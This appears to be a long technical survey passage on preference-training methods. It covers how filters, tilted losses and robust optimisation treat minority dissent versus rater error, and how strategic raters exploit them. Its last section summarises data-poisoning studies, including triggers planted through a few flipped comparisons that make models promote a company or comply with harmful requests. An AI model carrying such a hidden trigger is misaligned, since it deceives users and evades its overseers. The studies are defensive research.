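Repeating questions costs money, but a developer who knows which rater made each choice can get some of the same information from different prompts. Suppose there are ten questions like the café one, each with a 70/30 vote. If the minority votes are random slips, only about one rater in 600 will choose caution eight or more times, but if they come from a stable camp, 30% of raters will. This works only if the ten questions all bring out the same preference, and someone has to judge whether they do.

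Where a rater's disagreements fall matters as well as how many there are. In a set of 100 pairs, 20 of them about tone, two raters might each contradict the majority 15 times. A careless rater's contradictions would be scattered, with about three on the tone pairs. A rater who dislikes bluntness might have all 15 on the tone pairs and agree with the majority about sums and dates.

A single reliability score can't capture this difference. RE-PO can keep one for each rater, and if the model's predictions are nearly certain for all 100 pairs, both raters score about 0.85. Suppose each then makes another choice that the model gives a 5% chance. RE-PO's formula counts that choice as 0.23 of a vote for the reply the rater picked and 0.77 of a vote for the other one. This corrects the careless rater's slip, but it also turns most of the other rater's objection into support for bluntness.

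Cao and colleagues tested these scores on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified raters. Most raters scored near 1, but a minority scored much lower. The low scores remained when the researchers changed the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99 and when they changed the base model. The researchers describe the low scorers as noisy, but the scores measure agreement with the model's evolving estimate of a collective preference, and two base models trained on the same votes will probably produce similar estimates. Nobody re-asked the low-scoring raters, so the experiment doesn't show how many were careless.

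Group membership can also help distinguish dissent from error. Suppose a hundred raters compare a joke about a small religion with a milder joke, and fifteen choose the milder one. Ten of the hundred belong to the religion, and nine of those ten are among the fifteen. Random slips at a rate of 15% would account for only one or two of the ten, so carelessness is a very poor explanation. This evidence isn't always conclusive, since a group may differ because the instructions were unclear in its language. When nobody has recorded membership, developers sometimes look for groups in the gradients that examples produce.

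Raters' stated reasons are the most direct evidence. Anyone can check a rater's claim that the other reply named the wrong president, but there is nothing to correct if the rater says that people about to risk their savings deserve gentleness. In HateXplain, the words that raters highlighted served as their reasons, and these suggested sincere disagreement. But people often make up their reasons afterwards, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove why a rater made a choice.

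### Methods that treat dissent as noise

Some methods don't try to tell dissent from error. The early draft by Cao and colleagues states that legitimate disagreements arise from people's different perspectives, but calls them "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that learns one unified preference. This correctly describes the data on a single pair, and is the same point as the argument from identical votes. It doesn't follow that the algorithm should remove both. If 30% of people want caution, a model that gives caution no weight misrepresents what people want. The version published in 2026 instead justifies the same equations by citing mistakes and unreliable raters, which better fits what the equations do.

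*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit about the choice. It presents Adaptive-DPO, a method for training image generators that gives less weight to "minority samples", which include both annotation errors and "valid but niche preferences that conflict with majority standards". In one example, 25 people compared two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left one, but the training data recorded a choice for the right one. That 72/28 split is almost the same as the café vote, and the method is designed to give the recorded choice less weight.

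For each comparison, the method measures how strongly the model contradicts the recorded choice and how much this varies between the current model and averaged copies of its earlier states. It multiplies the two measures to get a score u and gives the comparison a weight of 1/(1 + ku), where k is a setting. The paper calls the measures "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but the "annotators" are all snapshots of one model. The method never compares one human rater's choices with another's, so the score contains none of the evidence that could identify a rater who consistently disagrees with the others.

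To test their detector, Zhang and colleagues created minority samples by flipping labels at random and showed that higher scores went with more flipped labels. They admit that real minority samples follow a different distribution. In effect, they tested the detector on errors, then used it on data that mixed errors with differences in taste.

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, allows for ties as well as correct and flipped labels. This is an improvement, because a pair without a clear winner needn't affect what the model learns. But none of the three options describes a pair on which 70% of people sincerely want one reply and 30% sincerely want the other. Either label is correct for such a pair, and the pair isn't a tie. This may be why the method barely reacted to real disagreement on MultiPref.

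The method bases its weights on how far a comparison's margin lies from a running average. Some comparisons always fall below average, even in a dataset with no mistakes. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, the method put 26.5% of its total weight on "flipped", and with 30% flipped it put 47% there. So the weight rises with the share of errors but greatly overstates it, unless the original data already contained many errors. The researchers warn against reading the weights as an audit of the dataset. They also report that the "flipped" weight predicted fairly well where an independent reward model would disagree with the label. This is some evidence that the method isn't just confirming its own early mistakes, though both models could simply favor the majority's preferences.

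### Auditing with a chosen standard

Influence functions offer a more explicit kind of audit. Min and colleagues start with a small validation set of comparisons they trust. For each training comparison, they estimate whether giving it more weight would raise or lower the reward model's loss on that set. The comparisons that would raise the loss most are the most suspect.

To test this, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH and flipped 6.56% of the labels so that longer replies won. Their validation set contained comparisons in which the better reply was also short. Given one flipped and one unflipped comparison chosen at random, the method ranked the flipped one as more suspicious 80% of the time, against about 60% for the other scoring methods. For flips that favoured flattering replies, the figure was 71%. As few as 50 validation examples were enough, but when the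 validation set came from a different dataset, the figure for the length test fell to 62%.

Because identical votes can come from dissent or error, telling the two apart requires added information. Here that information is the validation set, which determines what counts as a bias. If the set consists of concise replies, the method flags people who chose long ones. Some of them were probably fooled by padding, and others may have wanted the detail. In the unaltered data, human checkers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. The rate of mislabelling was more than three times that in a random sample. The ranking is therefore a good guide to which comparisons people should recheck, but deleting all 100 would remove almost as many correct labels as wrong ones.

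Another experiment by Min and colleagues shows how easily a difference in priorities can be treated as an error. They simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who gave every reply the same scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity and differed only in how much weight they put on each. The researchers used influence functions to find which of Bob's choices fitted Alice's validation set worst, then used those choices to adjust his weights. This raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8%.

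If Alice is a doctor and the replies are about drug doses, this is good training for Bob. But Bob applied his own priorities consistently, as a dissenting rater does, and didn't misread or misclick anything. The method corrected him because the experiment defined Alice as right. The standard is at least visible here, so anyone can ask who chose the validation set and whether Bob should have had a say in it. That is harder to do when the standard is whatever the model has learned so far.

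### The case for filtering

Keeping every label isn't neutral either, because errors harm everyone who uses the model, and on questions such as drug doses no group gains from them. In a pilot study for Adaptive-DPO, flipping 20% of the labels cut an image model's reward score from 0.16 to 0.00, which wiped out about half of the gain from preference training. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding ten percentage points of label noise lowered a model's win rate by up to thirty points.

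Minorities may lose the most when dissent cannot be told from error. Suppose 10% of people hold some view and 20% of all labels are mistakes. Then 26% of labels support the view, but only 8 of those 26 points come from people who hold it. The other 18 are mistakes by the majority. The view looks more popular than it is, and anyone who studies the labels supporting it to learn what the minority wants will mostly be studying the majority's mistakes.

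Noise also makes each comparison less informative. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a group needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision. A majority with 9,000 comparisons still has enough data, but a minority with 1,000 is left with the equivalent of 360, which may be too few to learn its preferences at all. A filter that removed only mistaken labels would help such a group more than almost any change to the loss.

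This is a strong argument, and I expect most dissenting raters would accept it. But it supports filters that remove slips, while most of the filters above remove anything to which the model assigns a low probability.

 

### When filtering becomes silencing

A filter silences a group, rather than cleaning the data, when three conditions hold together:

1. The question is one that people's wishes settle, such as how bluntly to advise someone, and not one with an answer that anyone can check.
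2. The group's choices are sincere, and its members would stand by them on a second look with the instructions clear.
3. The filter keeps those choices at a lower rate than it keeps the majority's sincere choices on the same pairs.

The size of the harm follows from the third condition. Let a share μ of people belong to the minority, let s be the rate at which its sincere choices survive the filter, and let t be the rate for the majority's. Once the slips are gone, the minority's share of the remaining votes is

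μs / (μs + (1 − μ)t)

If the filter keeps minority and majority choices at the same rate (s = t), the minority's share stays at μ and the filter only reduces the amount of data. If a 30% minority's choices survive half as often as the majority's, its share falls to 18%. If they survive a tenth as often, it falls to 4%.

A drop in recorded dissent doesn't prove silencing. If the true preference is 75/25 against caution and 10% of votes are slips, caution gets 30% of the recorded votes, and a perfect filter would lower that to 25%. A final share of 25% doesn't prove that the filter worked either, since the surviving votes could be the slips. The developer has to compare s with t.

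Filters based on margins meet the third condition almost by design. Once the model favours the majority's reply, a filter that removes the lowest margins removes the minority's judgements first. Check questions with known answers are safer, because they remove dissenters and majority raters equally often if carelessness is equally common in both groups. Consistency checks fall somewhere in between, as the stricter panel in PluriHarms suggests.

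Very small groups are the hardest case, because a filter can be right about most of the votes it deletes and still delete all of a group's votes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 raters hold a view and 2% of votes are slips. About 296 recorded votes support the view, 98 of them sincere and 198 accidental. Deleting all 296 would be correct for two thirds of them but would leave the group with no votes. Asking those 296 people again would require only 3% more labels. About 96 of the sincere raters and 4 of the others would repeat their choice, so 96% of the repeated votes would be sincere, provided that the slips were independent and nobody took the second question as a hint to change their answer.

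## Giving more weight to badly fitted examples

A margin-based filter deletes the comparisons that the model fits worst. Some researchers recommend giving these comparisons more weight instead. If a model serves some group poorly, that group's comparisons will have high losses, so weighting them more heavily should move the model back towards the group.

### One formula for both policies

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, cover both policies with one formula. They replace the average loss with a tilted loss:

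(1/t) × log(average of exp(t × loss))

The tilt, t, can be positive or negative, and as it approaches zero the formula becomes the ordinary average. In each training step, an example's weight is proportional to exp(t × loss). Suppose nine of ten comparisons have a loss of 0.2 and the other has a loss of 3. The high-loss comparison gets 10% of the weight at t = 0, about 65% at t = 1 and under 1% at t = −1. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, 2021) associates raising the influence of outliers with fairness and lowering it with robustness.

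With DPO's loss, −log σ(m), the tilt connects three losses from earlier sections. At t = 1, exp(loss) is 1 + exp(−m), so the best fit is that of the exponential loss. At t = −1, exp(−loss) is σ(m), so the best fit is that of the sigmoid loss. On a single free pair where a share p of raters prefer the first reply, the fitted probability q of that reply satisfies

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1 + t)) for t above −1

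| Tilt t | Weight of the example with loss 3 | Fit to a 70/30 vote | Fit to a 90/10 vote | Same best fit as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 57% | 68% | |
| 1 | 65% | 60% | 75% | exponential loss |
| 0 | 10% | 70% | 90% | DPO |
| −½ | 2.7% | 84% | 99% | |
| −1 | 0.7% | certainty | certainty | sigmoid loss |

A positive tilt moves every split vote towards a tie. This gives dissenting raters more weight than their share of the votes, but it does the same for mistakes. If everyone prefers one reply but 10% of the votes are mistakes, the recorded votes split 90/10, and a tilt of 1 produces a fit of 75/25.

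When pairs share parameters, a positive tilt can also produce a model that disagrees with every rater. In the example of the ten raters whose choices depended on one parameter, θ, the model agrees with seven of them only if θ is above 4 and with the other three only if θ is below −4. At t = 1, θ settles at 0.42, which gives margins of −3.58 for the seven and −4.42 for the three. The margins are nearly equal, but both are negative, so the model contradicts all ten raters.

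### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) offers a justification for the positive tilt. The people who use a model may differ from the raters who trained it. The developer decides how large a difference to guard against, then looks for the model that does best under the least favourable distribution within that limit:

minimise, over models, the largest average loss under any distribution within distance ρ of the data

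The inner step reweights the comparisons to make the model's average loss as high as possible. If the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ shrinks as ρ grows. This is a tilt with t = 1/τ.

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) apply these weights to DPO and call the method KLDPO. Their second method, WDPO, lets the adversary alter the examples themselves. In practice, it adds a penalty based on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in its inputs.

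One of their experiments comes close to the problem of underrepresented preferences. They trained GPT-2 on comparisons that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, with a small weight on anger, then evaluated it under mixtures that gave anger increasing weight. DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training and got much worse as the two diverged, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable. But every label came from a single score that blended the two emotions, so no rater in the data consistently preferred anger. The experiment therefore tests how the methods handle a shift in one shared taste, not whether they protect a dissenting group.

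They also trained Llama models on preferences from the reward model ArmoRM and tested them on standard benchmarks. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Maths (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MUSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The gains are large, but so is the drop in multistep reasoning, and none of these benchmarks measures whose preferences the model learned. The training data also suited the method unusually well. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten replies and paired the one that ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest, so there were few careless or contested labels for the weights to magnify. A τ of 0.005 corresponds to a tilt of 200, which gives a comparison about seven times the weight if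 its loss is 0.01 higher. With human raters, a few rating mistakes could dominate a training step at a setting like that.

Training for the worst case may also need more data. In the guarantees that Xu and colleagues prove, halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons for DPO and sixteen times as many for KLDPO or WDPO. They leave open whether a better proof would close this gap.

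Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, object that an adversary who can reweight everything may concentrate on prompts and replies that hardly ever occur. Their method, DPO-PRO, which penalises confidence where the preference signal is weak, therefore lets the adversary change only the vote on each pair. If a share s of raters chose the reply that the model disfavours, the worst case raises it to

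s + √(ρ × s(1 − s)), up to a maximum of 1

With ρ = 0.05, the 30% who chose the cautious café reply count as 40%, and a 2% minority counts as 5%. A strange comparison can't dominate training, because each adjustment applies only within its own pair. But the developer needs an estimate of the vote share, and if all the recorded votes went one way, the adjustment is zero, so a minority the developer never sampled gets no protection.

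### Dr. DPO tilts the other way

The name "Dr. DPO" is short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO", and Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present it as training against the worst case. Its loss is

−β′ × log(average of exp(log σ(m)/β′))

This is the tilted loss with t = −1/β′, so it gives less weight to comparisons that the model contradicts. The sign is negative because Wu and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood over possible reweightings of the data, whereas ordinary DRO would maximise the loss. Since the log-likelihood is the negative of the loss, their "adversary" picks the weights that give the model the lowest loss.

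The same substitution affects their main guarantee, that Dr. DPO's loss is, apart from sampling error, an upper bound on the loss under an ideal, correctly labelled distribution. Their proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, which gives a lower bound on the loss instead.

Dr. DPO's negative tilt is a reasonable way to handle errors if contradicted labels are mostly wrong. Wu and colleagues give a toy example with one correct comparison, at a log-likelihood of −0.1, and one flipped comparison, at −1.0. With the example's β′ of 0.1, the method gives them weights of about 2 and 0. At the recommended default, β′ = 1, the weights would be 1.42 and 0.58.

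Dr. DPO's default, β′ = 1, is still strong enough to erase a minority's preferences. It sets the tilt to −1, so when Dr. DPO averages over the full dataset, it has the same best fit as the sigmoid loss and turns the café's 70/30 vote into a certainty.

Wu and colleagues tested the method with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's HH dialogues, flipping some of the labels at random.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out labels, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
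|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

The accuracy gains are consistent but moderate. The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's rose by five points when the researchers corrupted 40% of its data with random flips, which shouldn't have helped. Its 13-point lead over DPO in the last column is therefore probably due partly to chance or to the judge. In a later comparison, Cho and colleagues found that Dr. DPO performed about as well as DPO on average.

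Wu and colleagues take the improvement without added flips as a sign that HH already contained wrong labels. That may be true, but the result can't confirm it, because favoring the majority more strongly can also raise accuracy on held-out labels when the minority's labels are sincere.

#### Whether its pull fades to zero

Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the methods whose influence function is bounded but not redescending. This conflicts with the formula. Dr. DPO multiplies DPO's pull by the weight

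σ(m)^(1/β′) / (average of σ(m)^(1/β′) over the dataset)

As the margin of one comparison falls, the numerator goes to zero, while the denominator barely changes because it averages over everyone. The comparison's pull therefore falls to zero, and with β′ = 1 it does so at the same rate as under the sigmoid loss.

The disagreement comes from the average in the denominator of the weight. In the appendix to the Hölder-DPO paper, the theorem about Dr. DPO takes this average over only the flipped comparisons. A single flipped comparison is then divided by itself, so its weight is 1 however extreme it is, and the weights of several flipped comparisons must average 1. But the theorem's proof starts with an average over all the data, as Dr. DPO's definition does, and with that average the method is redescending.

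The restricted average would describe a training batch that contained only flipped comparisons. Batches matter in practice because training usually computes the average over a batch, not the whole dataset. In a batch of one, the example's weight is 1, so Dr. DPO is identical to DPO.

### Training for the worst-off group

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, training can protect groups directly. Group DRO does this by minimising the largest of the groups' average losses. A single rating error has little effect on the average of a large group, so group DRO is much less sensitive to errors than a strong tilt over individual comparisons.

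Two methods from 2024 applied this idea to language models. Group Robust Preference Optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues, computes a DPO loss on each group's dataset and trains the model under the weighting that makes the total loss largest. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, is the method that produced the short, positive film reviews. It learns a separate reward function for each group using expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing the groups and fitting their rewards. It then trains the language model for the group with the lowest expected reward.

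The film reviews had an answer that suited both groups, but on the café question the groups want opposite things. If d is the blunt reply's lead, the group losses are f(d) and f(−d), and the larger of the two is smallest at d = 0, which is a tie whether the groups split 70/30 or 99/1. Worst-group training finds compromises that training on the average loss would miss, but where no compromise exists, it gives a 1% minority as much say as the other 99%. The result then depends heavily on how the groups are defined. If the developer groups raters by country and each country is split 70/30, every group has the same average loss and the 30% gain nothing.

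Unreliable raters cause another difficulty. Suppose the members of one group all prefer the same replies but misclick 30% of the time. No model can get that group's average logistic loss below 0.61. Once every other group's loss is below 0.61, reducing it further doesn't improve the objective, although the model may still have plenty to learn from their comparisons.

More recent work has partly moved away from groups of raters. KLDPO needs no group labels. Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026) use groups in *φ-DPO*, but these are topics and tasks for models that handle images and text. They write the DPO gradient as a sum of each group's average gradient multiplied by its share of the data, which shows why large groups have more influence on training. In their science-question data, topics with few examples, such as grammar, had much lower accuracy than biology or physics. The same equation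 would apply to groups of raters, but adding data, which can help a topic with few examples, would not make two groups that want opposite replies agree.

### Unknown groups and outliers

Developers often don't have group labels. In *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) point out that labels are expensive and that someone has to anticipate which groups will matter. Without labels, developers have to identify badly served people by their high losses, but mistakes in the data have high losses too.

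Hashimoto and colleagues described this conflict in 2018. Their method, a form of DRO, leaves out every loss below a threshold η and minimises the average of (loss − η)² over the rest, so the worst-fitted examples get the most weight. They called it an open question whether an algorithm could be "both fair to unknown latent groups and robust" to outliers.

An example using the tilted loss illustrates the difficulty. Suppose 10% of comparisons come from dissenting raters and 5% are labeling mistakes. Each of these comparisons has a loss of 3, and the other 85% have a loss of 0.2.

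| Tilt t | Weight of dissenting raters | Weight of slips | Weight of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 26% |
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| −1 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 98.9% |

The dissenting raters have twice the weight of the slips in every row. Changing the tilt raises or lowers the weight of both groups, but it can't change their relative weight, because their losses are the same. Any method that does better has to use something besides the loss, such as an assumption about the size of groups or about how errors differ from dissent.

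#### Assuming a minimum group size

If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, the average of the highest α share of losses is at least as high as the worst-off group's average loss. Training can therefore limit that group's loss by reducing this average, without knowing who belongs to which group. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to estimate α while protecting privacy. Each person flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully whether they belong to the group, and on heads they flip again and let the second flip decide between yes and no. If 40% of people say yes, the group's true share is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 30%, though no single answer reveals whether that person is a member.

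The method offers no guarantee to groups smaller than α. It also fails if errors are common. If 10% of comparisons are errors with the highest losses and α is 10%, the method trains only on errors. The bound still holds, but lowering it doesn't help the worst-off group. Li, Yao and colleagues also offer a variant that uses each example's gradient to find and remove outliers.

#### Discarding the highest losses first

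DORO, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes a fixed fraction of examples with the highest losses and then applies Hashimoto and colleagues' objective to the rest. It treats the worst-fitted examples as errors and the other badly fitted ones as coming from neglected people. As Zeng and colleagues point out, this works only if outliers have higher losses than examples from the minority.

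Errors sometimes have a higher loss than sincere minority votes. A slip on a simple sum contradicts a very confident prediction, while a sincere vote for caution on the café question has a loss of only 1.2 under a model that matches the 70/30 vote. But suppose 2% of people sincerely hold an unusual view. Under a model that matches the vote shares, their comparisons have a loss of 3.9, whereas a slip in favour of the unpopular reply on a 90/10 pair has a loss of 2.3, so DORO would discard the sincere comparisons first. Votes from smaller minorities have higher losses under such a model, which makes them harder for DORO to distinguish from errors.

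In practice, methods of this kind also don't fully remove the need for group labels. Zeng and colleagues note that the methods typically need true group labels in a validation set to choose their settings.

#### Two tilts

Li, Beirami and colleagues list handling outliers and promoting fairness at the same time among the uses of tilting. A single tilt over individual examples can't do both, but a negative tilt within each group can reduce the influence of outliers while a positive tilt across the groups' losses helps the worst-off group. This requires group labels and assumes that the members of a group agree. A woman who disagrees with most other women in the data, for example, would be treated as an outlier in her group and given less weight.

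#### Looking for coherent groups

Zeng and colleagues replace the loss with the gradient, which describes how much and in which direction an example would change the model's parameters. For a logistic classifier, the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the example's features. Well-fitted examples therefore have gradients near zero, while the gradients of badly fitted ones still point along their features. They expect a neglected group's gradients to point in similar directions and form a cluster, and an outlier's gradient to stand alone.

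The GraSP method trains an ordinary model, computes each example's gradient and clusters the gradients with DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and marks isolated points as noise. It then drops the isolated points and runs group DRO on the clusters. On Waterbirds, a set of images of two types of bird on two types of background, clustering by gradient recovered the true groups with a score of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. The best clustering of the original image features scored 0.39. Adding outliers left both scores unchanged. On a synthetic dataset with outliers, the advantage was smaller, 0.72 against 0.60.

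Clustering examples by their gradients can also be applied to comparisons. If a rater dislikes bluntness, the gradients from their objections all point towards gentler replies, while those from random slips usually point in many directions. Clustering therefore uses the pattern in a person's disagreements, which a loss-based method ignores.

GraSP can't distinguish a mistaken vote from a sincere one on the same pair, because their gradients are identical, so mistakes on contested questions will join the minority's cluster. The method also assumes that minorities are coherent and errors are not, and either assumption can be false. A rater whose view few others share appears as an isolated point, which GraSP drops. Errors can be systematic, as when many hurried raters pick the longer reply without reading it. Their gradients will form a cluster, and group DRO may raise its weight as though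 it were a neglected community. People who coordinate their votes to manipulate a model would also form a cluster.

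## Poisoned and strategic ratings

A training method that tolerates random errors from careless raters can still fail against raters who coordinate and know how the method works, because they can plan their votes around it.

Some false ratings are strategic rather than poisoned. A strategic rater misreports their sincere preference because the false report moves the model closer to what they want.

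### One voter, one unit of force

Suppose ten raters each mark a point on a plane to show how long and how gentle they want replies to be. Nine choose (0, 0). The tenth wants (5, 5) but reports (50, 50), which makes the average (5, 5). If the scale has no limits, one rater can move the average anywhere.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported points. On a line it is the ordinary median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes its principle as "one voter, one vote with a unit force". Each voter pulls the result towards their own point with a force of 1, however far away that point is, and the geometric median is where the forces cancel. In the example the result stays at (0, 0), because the tenth rater's single unit of force can't overcome the other nine.

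No minority can drag the geometric median arbitrarily far, even if its members collude. At a point far from the honest voters, their pulls all point back in nearly the same direction, and together they outweigh the minority's. If every honest voter is within a distance r of some centre and a share ε of all voters collude, balancing the forces keeps the result within

r × (1 − ε)/√(1 − 2ε)

of that centre. This is 1.001r for a 5% campaign, 1.74r at 45% and 3.6r at 49%. The colluders can still move the result inside the honest voters' range, and if those voters form two camps of similar size, that may be a long way.

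In alignment training, a rater's "point" could be the weights of a reward model fitted to that rater's choices, or the gradient those choices produce. Either would have many more than two dimensions, but the argument is the same.

### When exaggeration pays

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can bring the result closer to their ideal by misreporting it. The ordinary median on a line is strategyproof when the number of voters is odd, but the geometric median in two or more dimensions is not.

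Suppose three raters again choose a length and a gentleness. The first wants (0, 0). The second wants replies so long that this rater's pull always points along the length axis. The third wants short, gentle replies, at (0, 3.46). Three equal pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart, so honest ratings produce (1, 1.73), which is 2 away from the third rater's ideal. If the third rater instead claims to want (0, 5.20), the result moves to (1.5, 2.60), which is 1.73 away from the true ideal. The replies get longer, which the third rater dislikes, but the extra gentleness more than makes up for it.

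The gain here is a factor of 1.15. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed factor bounds the gain in every case. The worst cases arise when the other voters lie almost along a line, and the strategic voter's ideal has to be in a very precise place.

Large electorates are safer. If the other voters' points come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, the possible gain from lying depends on how unevenly those voters resist movement in different directions. When they resist equally in every direction, the gain disappears as the electorate grows. When they resist 100 times as strongly in one direction as in another, the guaranteed limit on the gain is a factor between 5 and 100. One voter in a million can still shift the result only a tiny distance, so a large factor is possible only for someone whose ideal is already very close to the result. The guarantee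 doesn't cover campaigns, because their members don't vote independently.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also worry about what happens when every rater is strategic. A strategic rater's best report tends to lie closer to the line along which the others already disagree. If raters disagree mainly about bluntness, they gain by exaggerating their views on it. Their reports then differ even more on bluntness, which makes further exaggeration more rewarding. Eventually the reports may contain almost no information about anything else. Rescaling the dimensions so that pulls along the polarised one count for less would reduce the incentive to exaggerate, but finding the right scaling is an open problem.

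Taking the median of each dimension separately is strategyproof for individuals, though not for groups, and it can give absurd results. If there are three qualities and each of three raters wants all the weight on a different one, this method gives no weight to any of them, while the geometric median gives each a third.

Making a training method strategyproof can also greatly reduce average welfare. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. Their proof uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. But ignoring strategy is risky too, since they also show that a single strategic rater can ruin the result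 of one existing method by overstating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group, isn't strategyproof either.

Their compromise fits a separate linear reward to each rater, takes the median of the fitted weights, and allows for the uncertainty in each fit. Under further assumptions about which policies are possible, raters gain less from lying as each supplies more comparisons. However, their bound on lost welfare tightens as raters are added only if the number of comparisons per rater grows faster than the square of the number of raters, which may be feasible with forty contractors but hardly with a million users.

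### Limits per comparison and per person

The bounded losses in earlier sections limit the influence of each comparison, while Kleine Buening and colleagues' median limits the influence of each rater. This difference matters whenever some people rate more than others.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons of the blunt and cautious replies to the café question. Fifty people supply ten each and always choose the blunt reply. One other account supplies the other 500 and always chooses the cautious reply. Logistic loss then gives a fit of 50% for each reply. Limiting each comparison's influence doesn't help, because none of the 500 has more influence than any other comparison. A redescending loss might ignore the 500, but from a different starting point it would ignore the fifty people's comparisons instead. If the developer averages within each account first, the single account counts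 as one vote in 51, and the fit is 98% for the blunt reply.

Now suppose the same person opens fifty accounts and submits ten comparisons from each.

| How the person submits 500 comparisons | Share of comparisons | Share of accounts | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Fifty accounts | 50% | 50% | 2% |

The limit per account now fails as well, and the fit is a tie again. A geometric median over accounts is at its breakdown point, because half of the accounts are hostile. Only a limit per person would work, and that requires a way to establish who is a person, such as checking identities or making new accounts harder to create. No loss function can establish this, because the loss depends only on the comparisons.

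Even with a perfect limit per person, whoever assigns the work can still skew the results by choosing who rates what. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated this in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, using honest judgments of whether a chatbot's replies were safe. Each of 104 people judged three replies, and each reply had three judges with a fixed gender balance. The simulated organiser used people's past judgments to send each reply to those most likely to call it unsafe. A language model trained on the resulting judgments flagged 72% of new replies as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignment ignored past judgments.

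The effect varied a lot. On another split of the same data, the flag rate rose only from 0% to 5%, and ratings of hazards in road videos moved by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction. These shifts occurred even though nobody lied or did more than their share of the work. In the video task, Liu and colleagues reduced the organiser's influence by fixing some assignments in advance with a rule that didn't use anyone's judgments.

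### How little poisoned data it takes

Most experiments on poisoned preference data plant a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of Anthropic's HH comparisons so that the chosen replies to triggered prompts mentioned a particular company or political subject. They trained 22 models with DPO. The trigger raised the rate of such mentions by 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and by 82 in the most vulnerable. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the rise was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

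In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, flipping 2% of the DPO pairs succeeded every time. When they instead used reinforcement learning with a reward model, flipping even 5% of the reward model's training pairs had no meaningful effect. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the language model already produces. The reward-model attack worked when they also poisoned 2% of the examples that had earlier taught the model to refuse, although either attack would have looked harmless if tested alone.

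Random errors have to be much more common than poisoned ratings to do comparable damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that randomly swapping about 16% of the labels in the HH data halved the average margin of a reward model with 86 million parameters. For a 2-billion-parameter model, it took about 33%. The poisoning experiments measured something different, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast makes sense because random swaps largely cancel out, while poisoned examples all push the model the same way. The trigger also separates poisoned examples from everyone else's comparisons, so no honest rater contradicts them. The model soon fits them well, so limiting the pull of badly fitted comparisons doesn't reduce their influence.

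Attackers may not need access to the dataset. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that users who could only write prompts and rate the model's replies made it adopt false claims with a small amount of feedback.

### Robust losses against chosen flips

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested directly whether robust losses help. They flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, a rate they call a severe stress test. They chose the pairs to flip in three ways: at random, for the largest effect, or to steer the model towards a target. The table shows how far each trained policy was from the one that DPO learned from the unflipped labels, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence over 100 candidate replies per prompt. Lower values are better.

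| Method | No flips | Random | Largest effect | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
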